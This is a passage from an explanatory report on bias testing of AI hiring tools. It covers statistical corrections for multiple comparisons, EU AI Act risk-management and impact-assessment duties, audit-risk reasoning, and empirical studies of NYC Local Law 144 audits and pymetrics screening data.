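- **Stakes.** Cases that the researchers had rated as higher-stakes also received higher priority, with a coefficient of 0.17. This can't be compared directly with the 0.36, because stakes were a rating and unanimity was a yes-or-no feature.
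- **Breadth of relevance.** Some participants favoured situations that affect more people. One preferred a case about meals to one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats". The evidence here is weaker, because it comes from written comments. The statistical model included a rating of how frequent each situation was, but the paper reports no separate result for it.

The comments also show why people dismissed some disparities. In 28 of 451 explanations from 88 participants, people dismissed a disparity as realistic. In the siren case, 16 of 20 female personas set off the siren, compared with 3 of 20 male ones. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, but another thought it was what a woman would do. Participants defended a disparity by appealing to a stereotype in 13 comments, and rejected a disparity because it contradicted a stereotype in nine.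 Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall, and participants often found it believable that non-binary people would seek privacy, but the study doesn't establish that this belief caused the low ranking.

The size of a disparity may still matter. Every case in the study had already passed a significance test, and the participants knew this, so the study can't show whether people would treat a disparity of 0.02 like one of 0.50. But it counts against ranking risks by disparity alone. A disparity measures how differently a system treats groups, while expected harm also depends on what is at stake and how many people the system affects. The participants seem to have taken the stakes into account.

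Disparities also aren't directly comparable when the number of groups differs. If every persona chose by tossing a coin, the expected gap between the highest and lowest groups would be about 0.19 with three groups of 20 and about 0.28 with six. The race cases had six groups and the gender cases three, so a gap of 0.30 is much less surprising for race.

However, participants' votes are not a good substitute for measured disparity. An assessor who relied on these votes would give a low rank to disparities that match common stereotypes. The participants were also not a representative sample of the public or of the groups concerned. Their comments are more useful than their votes because the comments contain objections that an assessor can investigate.

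### False alarms in a wide search

A wide search also finds disparities that aren't real. If a tester makes 100 independent comparisons on an unbiased tool at the 5% significance level, about five will be false alarms.

When real bias is rarer, a larger share of the results a test flags are false alarms. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) shows that if almost no jobs involve discrimination, most investigations based on ordinary significance tests will be false accusations. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 comparisons, of which 10 involve real bias, and the test detects all 10. At a 5% significance threshold, the other 990 produce about 50 false alarms, so about five out of six flags are wrong.

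The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons and a 5% significance level, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.0005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) suggests the correction for independent groups and says that overlapping groups need more care. The 5% limit still holds when groups overlap, but the correction can then be stricter than necessary.

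With a threshold this strict, the tester will miss some real differences. If a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the p-value is about 0.03, which is significant for a single test but far above the corrected threshold of 0.0005. The tester would need about 270 men and 270 women with the same pass rates to meet that threshold.

A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of flags that are false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to differences between groups in three steps:

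1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the last one that is no larger than its position in the list, divided by the number of comparisons and multiplied by 0.05.
3. Flag that result and every result above it in the list.

In an example with 100 p-values, the six smallest are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0014, 0.0019, 0.012 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first six positions are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020, 0.0025 and 0.0030, so the procedure flags the first four results. Bonferroni would flag only the first, and an uncorrected test would flag all six. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that every flag is false if no group is really worse off. In that case, the procedure limits the chance of flagging any group at all.

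The method suits hiring tools. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that, in large samples, it also works for overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no, such as whether an applicant passes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) uses it in a test that makes up to 90 comparisons to check recruitment software for bias.

Some programs search through thousands of subgroups for the one that a system treats worst. With so many subgroups, one can look badly treated by chance. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) corrects for this by randomly shuffling the labels that show who belongs to a protected group and running the entire search again. Repeating this many times shows how bad the worst subgroup tends to look by chance. The original finding counts only if it is more extreme than 95% of these results. This takes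 a lot of computing, since 1,000 shuffles require 1,000 extra searches.

Alexander and colleagues did not correct for their repeated attempts. With three attempts at the 5% level, a pairing with no real disparity has about a 14% chance of producing a false positive. Even if none of the 804 pairings had involved a real disparity, the search could have produced about 115 cases. It produced 506, so chance can't explain most of them.

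Individual cases are less certain. One about reserving childcare had a p-value of about 0.036. Even if each pairing counted as a single comparison, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit would be about 0.03, so this case would not be significant. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of about 0.00006. The smallest in the published examples is 0.0005, so none of them would meet it.

The other remedy is to test the flagged results again on fresh data. Each false alarm has a 5% chance of being flagged again at the same significance level, so an average of 0.25 out of five false alarms would remain. For the agent study, this would mean generating new personas for the 506 situations, which would be a stronger check than giving the old personas to other models.

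### Choosing where to search

People who favour risk-led testing reply that even a wide search depends on earlier choices. Alexander and colleagues covered many activities but only three social dimensions. They didn't test age, disability, religion or combined groups such as Black women, and they took the activities from a US survey. Adding age and disability would have raised the number of pairings between activities and dimensions from 804 to 1,340, and testing the five dimensions two at a time would have added another 2,680. Cost had already stopped them from generating more cases.

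Yee and colleagues also had to narrow their search. They dropped groups with fewer than 100 photographs, which left only Black and White men and women. Their test could not have found the age bias that outsiders discovered a few months later.

Test results also depend on the setting. When Yee and colleagues had the model score each photograph separately instead of joining two together, its preference for White men over Black men reversed. A tester has to know how people use a product to decide which of these results is relevant, and a risk assessment provides that kind of information.

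However, a tester can choose groups and settings without estimating how severe or likely any harm is, for example by taking a broad list of groups from a census or from users' complaints. Hasan and colleagues already use press reports of complaints to list harms before ranking them. They could add a wide search at that stage and keep the rest of their method.

Whether wide testing is worthwhile depends on the data. With artificial résumés, testers can search widely and retest whatever they find. Real applications are scarcer, and correcting for each extra comparison makes real differences harder to detect. A vendor whose search produced 506 disparities would probably have enough real data to check only a few of them, so it would need to choose them by estimating how much harm each disparity could do.

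## How laws and auditing standards connect risk assessment and testing

The European Union's AI Act leaves the choice of tests mostly to the company that builds the system. The Act sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems, and it classifies hiring tools as high-risk. It calls the vendor of such a tool the "provider" and the employer that uses it the "deployer".

### What Article 9 requires

The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current text of the rule on risk management. The vendor has to carry out four steps, and repeat them for as long as the system is in use:

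1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that show up in data collected after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt measures to deal with the risks.

The vendor must first try to remove or reduce a risk through the system's design, then control what remains, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, and it covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, if few women apply because of how an employer words its advertisement, Article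 9 doesn't require the vendor to address that.

Testing should help the vendor find the most suitable measures and should ensure that the system works consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. The vendor can test at any time during development but must do so before the system goes on sale. The vendor must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

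Article 9 doesn't define "probabilistic threshold", but a reasonable reading is a limit on an error rate, plus a required level of confidence that the system stays within it. For example, the vendor of the ranking tool could require the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for each group's false negative rate to be below 20%. If the tool misses 45 of 300 qualified people in a group, the rate is 15% and the interval runs from about 11% to 19.5%, so the tool passes. If it misses 15 of 100, the rate is still 15%, but the interval runs from about 9% to 23%, so the tool fails. This requirement makes a vendor that tests on too few people less likely to pass by luck.

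The wording of the threshold can decide the result. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare audits to statistical hypothesis tests, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. In the earlier example, the tool missed 36 of 150 qualified people in group B, with an interval from 17% to 31%. Because the interval includes 20%, the tool passes if the rule presumes it is acceptable until tests show a rate above 20%, but fails if the vendor has to show that the rate is below 20%. Article 9 allows the threshold to be worded either way.

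The vendor also sets the thresholds, and Article 9 doesn't require it to register them with anyone. Lam and colleagues read the Act as requiring vendors to disclose how they tested and justify their metrics. Those details belong in the technical documentation, which is written for authorities and assessment bodies rather than job applicants.

### Whether a bad result reopens the assessment

Article 9 only indirectly requires a vendor to change a risk rating after a failed test. The vendor must regularly review and update its risk management, and it can't sell a system whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. If the vendor assumed a false negative rate of 10% for group B and then measured 24%, it could hardly keep its old judgement without explaining why.

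The requirement to judge each hazard separately also helps, because a vendor that lists wrongful rejection in group B as its own hazard can't justify that hazard by pointing out that the tool reduces total misses. But the vendor decides how finely to divide the hazards.

The vendor of a hiring tool usually also checks its own compliance. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the kinds of system that outside bodies can seek approval to assess. The list includes biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely, but no hiring tools. A vendor's check of its own hiring tool isn't an audit in the sense used here, because it isn't independent, though Lam and colleagues cite an argument that the Act's compliance checks should count as audits.

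### Data for bias tests

Vendors must also have practices for detecting and correcting bias, as the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain. This is difficult in Europe because data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and health. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, lets vendors use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

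A vendor may use real sensitive data to test for bias only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. It must not share the data with other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect applicants' privacy, but read literally, they would prevent an outside auditor from rerunning the test on the same data. The vendor itself may no longer have the data when it updates the tool.

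Deployers can use sensitive data in the same way, and so can the makers of systems that aren't high-risk. Article 4a doesn't require any of them to look for bias.

### The deployer's assessment contains no test

Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain systems for credit and insurance. A city government that buys the ranking tool would therefore need an assessment, while an ordinary private employer would not.

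The assessment has six parts:

- how the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

None of the six parts requires a test. When describing the risks, the deployer must take into account the information the vendor supplies with the system, including the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The city can therefore get the vendor's test results, but they may not apply to the city's own use of the tool. If the vendor tested the tool on applicants for office jobs and the city uses it to hire bus drivers, the city could describe all six parts correctly without knowing how often the tool rejects good drivers.

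The deployer must update the assessment if it "considers" that any part has changed or is out of date. A test that revealed a high false negative rate for one group would be a good reason to update it, but the city doesn't have to run such a test. The city sends the results of the assessment to the market surveillance authority, using a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office is to provide. Since the 2026 amendment, it can reuse parts of the impact assessment required by data protection law.

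### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties for high-risk systems apply yet. The 2026 amendment moved the start date for hiring tools and most other high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as lifts, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* cites late technical standards and a lack of guidance as reasons for the delay.

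Some tools will be exempt for longer. If a vendor puts its ranking tool on the market in November 2027, the duties will apply only if the vendor later makes significant changes to the tool's design. Vendors and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes.

The standards matter because Article 9 is so general. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each published standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately.

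One standard has been harmonised so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the two European bodies that write these standards, announced it in July. The standard covers quality management and supports Article 17, which concerns the vendor's internal procedures. The regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert records that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. Following it gives vendors no presumption that they comply with Article 9.

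The standard for Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is still a draft. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Its table of contents lists testing between risk evaluation and risk control. This order fits Article 9, in which tests help the vendor choose its risk management measures. The draft also calls for a written test plan, kept in the same file as the risk records, so a reviewer could compare the risks with the tests.

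The draft requires vendors to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two vendors could therefore follow it, measure the same false negative rate of 24%, and disagree about whether that rate is acceptable. This flexibility makes sense for a standard that must cover both hiring tools and medical software, but applicants will learn little about how much risk a vendor accepted from knowing that it met the standard.

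National bodies were still collecting comments on the draft this autumn. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the end of the German consultation. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list, listed separate standards on bias and on conformity assessment as still in development. The bias standard is meant to cover measures as well as concepts, so it could narrow a vendor's choice of tests.

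CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to save time, the standards bodies can now skip the final vote on a standard if its consultation has a positive outcome, and leave the comments for the next version. A weakness that someone points out during the consultation could then remain in the first published version. Outsiders also have trouble following the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a 27 November request for more openness. Supporters of prescribed tests value public rule-making, and a standard written largely out of public view would lose some of that advantage.

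### Map, measure, manage

The US has no general law like Article 9, but many organisations use the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary. One of its four functions, "govern", sets up responsibilities and policies and runs throughout. The other three usually come in this order:

1. **Map.** The organisation describes the system, its setting and the people it could affect, and estimates how likely and how large each impact is.
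2. **Measure.** It chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant ones, and records which risks it can't or won't measure.
3. **Manage.** It decides whether to go ahead with the system and which risks to treat first, based on their impact, their likelihood and the available resources.

This is close to the process Hasan and colleagues recommend. The framework is cyclical, so an organisation can also map the risks again after measuring them.

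The requirement to record unmeasured risks is useful because readers can then see what a bias test didn't cover, even if the test found no problems. But NIST doesn't prescribe any measure or threshold, and an organisation can ignore a bad result without breaking the framework's rules.

International standards are similarly flexible. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. It recommends documenting the system's data, algorithms and models, as well as its likely benefits and harms. Test results can support this documentation. However, the standard contains only guidance, so an organisation can follow it without running any particular test.

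A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, does contain requirements. An organisation that wants certification must repeat its impact assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. The standard doesn't list a surprising test result as a reason to repeat an assessment, although such a result could lead the organisation to propose a significant change, which would require one.

### Audit risk

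Financial auditors have a more exact way to let a judgement of risk determine how much they test. They start from the risk that they will approve accounts containing a serious error, and split it into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that an error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. The auditor estimates the first two but can change only the third, by testing more or less.

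Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of at most 5%, and estimates an inherent risk of 80% and a control risk of 50%. The acceptable detection risk is:

0.05 / (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125, or 12.5%

If the company's controls fail entirely, control risk is 100% and the acceptable detection risk falls to 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25%, so the auditor must test more.

The amount of extra testing needed to reduce detection risk depends on the test. If an auditor examines n randomly chosen records for a problem that affects 5% of them, the chance of finding no examples is 0.95^n. The auditor needs 41 records to bring this below 12.5%, and 55 to bring it below 6.25%. Halving the detection risk therefore takes only about a third more records.

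The estimate of inherent risk matters more. If the auditor had put it at 20% instead of 80%, with control risk still at 50%, the acceptable detection risk would be 50% and testing 14 records would be enough. An auditor who wants to please a client, or trusts it too much, can therefore cut the testing by two-thirds and still follow the formula, which illustrates the usual objection to risk-led testing.

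The 5% is the chance that an error exists and no one catches it, not the chance that a clean report is wrong. The table follows 100 similar audits, assuming the auditor never raises a false alarm.

| | Controls catch half the errors | Controls catch nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with an error left after their own controls | 40 | 80 |
| Errors the auditor finds | 35 | 75 |
| Errors the auditor misses | 5 | 5 |
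| Clean reports | 65 | 25 |
| Share of clean reports that are wrong | 8% | 20% |

The auditor meets the 5% target in both cases, but a clean report on a company without working controls is wrong one time in five. Someone relying on the report would want to know about the controls as well as the verdict.

Financial auditors deal with severity outside the formula, by deciding how large an error must be to matter. An auditor of a hiring tool would also have to decide this before starting, for example by choosing how large a gap in false negative rates counts as a failure.

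### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies the same idea to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including LinkedIn. As Cen and Alur describe, each company assesses the risks its service poses to society, and an independent auditor checks each year whether the company has met its duties under the Act. Fines for noncompliance can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

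The platform estimates the risk of harm, such as discrimination or the spread of illegal content, while the auditor estimates the risk of a wrong conclusion about whether the platform obeyed the law. Lam and colleagues note that the European Commission's detailed rules require auditors to analyse this second risk when choosing their methods, and that the rules name inherent, control and detection risk.

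In these rules, inherent risk is the chance that a platform breaks a particular duty, given the nature of the duty and the service. Control risk and detection risk mean much the same as in finance. The rules set no percentages. Auditors analyze these risks for each duty before they start the audit, and must update the analysis if new evidence materially changes their view.

Suppose a job recommendation platform says that its staff check every new version of the software for gaps between men and women. The auditor might at first rate control risk as moderate and plan to read the records of those checks. If the records show that the staff skipped half the versions, the auditor has to rate control risk higher and lower detection risk, perhaps by testing the recommendations directly. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have at least enough access to do this by sending the system inputs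 they choose and seeing the outputs.

If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements in the report. The platform doesn't have to accept the auditor's view of the harm, but within one month it must explain how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead.

Platforms have published audit reports since late 2024. Because each report must include the auditor's risk analysis, readers can check whether the testing matches it. The report should describe more or stronger tests for duties where the auditor rated the controls as weak than for duties with good controls. If it describes the same interviews and document reviews for every duty, the risk analysis probably had little influence on the testing.

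### Who assesses, who tests and who must respond

| Rules | Who assesses the risks | Who chooses the tests | Must anyone revise the assessment after a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | The vendor | The vendor, which sets metrics and thresholds in advance | Yes, in effect, but the vendor judges when |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some other deployers | Nobody, because no test is required | Only if the deployer considers the assessment out of date |
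| NIST framework | The organisation that adopts it | The same organisation, starting with the largest risks | No, because it is voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The organisation that adopts it | The same organisation | No, because it is guidance |
| Digital Services Act | The platform assesses harms, and the auditor assesses audit risk | The auditor, for the audit | The auditor must update the audit risk analysis, and the platform must respond to recommendations |

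New York City's Local Law 144 is the exception to this pattern because it specifies the test but does not require a risk assessment or a response to the result.

The Digital Services Act has the strongest link between risk and testing, because an outside auditor chooses the tests and must change them when the evidence changes. But the platform pays the auditor, who therefore still has an incentive to estimate inherent risk in the platform's favor. The auditor is also only required to update its estimate of the chance that its own opinion is wrong. If a test showed that a platform's recommendations disadvantage women, the platform could still argue in its response that its own assessment of the harm was right.

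Under Article 9, a vendor could miss its own threshold, decide that the risk was still acceptable and leave the rating unchanged, and no outsider would know unless an authority asked for the file. The standards bodies could make such decisions easier to check by requiring vendors to state, next to each threshold, which risk rating will change if the system misses it.

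## How well prescribed bias tests have detected discrimination

Researchers have checked what the test prescribed by New York City's Local Law 144 has found since the law took effect in July 2023. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every bias audit that employers, vendors and auditors had made public by early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection of audits. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each tool and position separately. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

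### What the published audits reported

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone. So the prescribed test can reveal disparities, and some employers publish them.

Some groups are very small, and an audit that covers a dozen or more groups is more likely to find a low ratio by chance, so this result doesn't show that 53% of the tools are biased.

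A high ratio isn't very reassuring either. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of records from the tool's real use, and at least one audit took its applicants' scores from a random-number generator. With random scores, about half of every group will score above the median, so in large groups the impact ratios will be close to 1 whether or not the tool is biased.

In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which job the tool was for. The law doesn't require employers to state this, but a reader can't judge a ratio without it. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Four large employers' reports on one vendor's tools seemed to include results from the same analyses.

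In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. The law's definition rules this out because auditors are supposed to divide by the highest selection rate. Most of these audits came from one firm, which described its method of choosing a comparison group. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the last group's ratio is 0.75 when the auditor divides by the first group's rate, but 0.90 when the auditor divides by the second's. Two auditors with the same data can therefore get different numbers, although supporters of fixed tests expect them to get the same one.

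### Bounds for missing data

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The auditor has to report how many people the calculation leaves out, but not how the tool treated them.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the results. They took one group at a time and assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to it. The group's selection rate is then lowest if the tool rejected all of them and highest if it passed them all:

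lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

They divided both rates by the selection rate of the most selected group, which they left unchanged.

For example, suppose a tool passes 90 of 200 applicants in one group, or 45%, and 50% of applicants in the group with the highest selection rate. The published ratio for the first group is 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 belong to the first group and none passed, that group's selection rate would be 90/250, or 36%, and its ratio would be 0.72.

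The applicants who leave the question blank probably don't all belong to one group, so Gerchick and colleagues also tried the milder assumption that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. If the group makes up a fifth of the known applicants, then only 10 of the 50 unknown applicants belong to it. The table shows both assumptions and a third case in which the auditor also knows that the tool passed 25 of the 50.

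| What the auditor assumes or knows about the 50 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All could belong to the group | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| A fifth belong to the group | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Any of them could belong to the group, and 25 of the 50 passed | 0.80 | 1.02 |

In the audits that gave the number of applicants with unknown demographics, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the first assumption, and 28% under the second. These figures show how often the published data can't rule out a ratio below 0.8, not how common discrimination is. For very small groups, such as Native American applicants, even a little missing data meant that the true ratio could be almost any value.

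The third row shows an easy improvement. The vendor already knows which of the unknown applicants its tool passed, so the auditor could publish their selection rate without collecting more personal information. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require this.

Some auditors and vendors drew confident conclusions from incomplete data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The two audits they cite are by BABL AI, the firm behind the papers by Hasan and colleagues and by Lam and colleagues. The lack of published failures doesn't prove that the firm is lenient, because clients may not publish them. But the passes suggest that the extra criteria Lam and colleagues favour, including a risk assessment, don't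 solve the problem of missing data.

### Audits that nobody sees

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the use of a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

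The other 253 didn't necessarily break the law. An employer might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that its recruiters give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. Outsiders can't check that decision, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

Nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% in the later study, which is the share of audits with at least one low ratio. The 386 ratios came from 13 different reports, about 30 per report. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, a report with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of including at least one low ratio.

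Published ratios probably look better than unpublished ones. Several auditors in a related study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and some thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would violate the four-fifths rule. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 from its website, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense because the maximum fine is $547,500 a year, according to *Null Compliance*, while a discrimination case that relied on the published figures could cost far more.

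This matters more because the city fails to find some employers that break the law. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit. Applicants most need a regulator in those cases, because they can't complain about a tool they don't know exists.

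*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the enforcing agency had found one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

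### Four million applications to one vendor

Researchers can't tell from a published audit what its method misses, so they need the underlying data. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained such data from a vendor called pymetrics. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could remove confidential information from the paper but couldn't veto its findings.

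Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score below 0.5 as a rejection, following pymetrics' practice. Employers made the final decisions, but with an average of 2,404 applications per position, they were unlikely to look at applicants the tool didn't recommend.

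The researchers first pooled all the applications. Black applicants had the lowest pass rate, but the ratio of their rate to that of White applicants was still 0.90, so a report based on the pooled figures would have raised no concern. The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference remained statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits false alarms.

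| Group | Pass rate, all positions pooled | Ratio to White applicants | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |

About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their own group. For Black women, the figure was 44%. If the tool had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed, or about 29 more in every 100.

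Chance does not explain the pattern well. Comparing every group with the best-performing group will produce some extra false alarms, but these would affect White applicants too, and the researchers found adverse impact against them in only four positions.

Pooling positions only within each type of occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. The pooled ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 17% of those positions had adverse impact against them. Only architecture and engineering jobs had pooled ratios below 0.8.

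About 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race, so Bommasani and colleagues think their results understate the number of people affected. The study also covers only one vendor, and tools that read résumés may behave differently from games. The researchers couldn't tell whether the people who passed were better at the job, or whether the vendor could have built an equally useful model with smaller gaps. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate an employer, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

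### How pooling hides a disparity

Pooling can hide discrimination in some positions behind fair treatment in others, as in the earlier example of ten employers sharing one audit. It can also make opposite disparities cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, imagines a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

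| | Group 1 passed | Group 2 passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Finance jobs | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool's ratio is below four-fifths for both kinds of job, and chance would rarely produce gaps this large. But the pooled ratio is 1.00, indicating no overall disparity. A Group 1 applicant for a finance job has half the chance of a Group 2 applicant, and the tool's more favourable treatment of warehouse applicants doesn't help them.

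Pooling results across jobs can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose the tool passes 80% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, whatever their group. If Group 1 sends 150 applications to the warehouse and 50 to finance, 130 of the 200 pass. If Group 2 does the reverse, 70 pass, and the pooled ratio of pass rates is 0.54. The ratio is low only because more of Group 2 applied to finance, where fewer applicants pass.

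US guidelines on hiring tests already apply the impact ratio to each job separately. But according to Bommasani and colleagues, the worked example in New York's rule appears to combine different positions as well as different employers. An auditor of pymetrics could therefore have followed the example and published the reassuring ratios from the first table.

### Earlier checks of the same vendor

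Other researchers had already examined pymetrics. In 2021, a university team published *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, an audit that the company paid for and some of its staff co-wrote. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the audit found that the seven models it inspected were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. In 2023, researchers at the company published an analysis of selection rates that pooled all applications and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law.

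All three findings can be true. The 2021 audit checked how the company built its models, but a model that treats groups equally on training data may not do so among later applicants. Black, Gillis and Hall showed this when they moved their mortgage models from Boston to a rural area. The audit also covered only seven models, while the later study covered 555. Even if the auditors had looked at outcomes for seven positions chosen at random, they would have had about a 46% chance of missing every position with adverse impact against Black applicants.

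The company's own analysis did use real outcomes, and many more of them, but pooled them in a way that hid the disparities. A larger sample wouldn't have revealed the disparities, because more data only makes a pooled ratio more precise.

### People rejected everywhere

The impact ratio compares groups, so it can't show whether the same individuals keep failing. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where someone applies to several positions and the tool recommends them for none. They worry that this will become common as more employers buy their tools from the same few vendors, which they call "algorithmic monoculture."

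Of people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all of them. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were, although this group had only 522 people. The average rejection rate across all positions was about 42%. If every decision were independent and had that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten. The researchers used a more careful baseline that accounted for each position's rejection rate, and also found far more systemic rejection than independent decisions would produce.

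Part of the cause is the vendor's reuse of results and models. It stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect nearly a year of applications. It also used 42 of its models at more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of these models would get the same score at another company that used it.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed the field experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to large US employers. The rate of systemic rejection in that experiment was about what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

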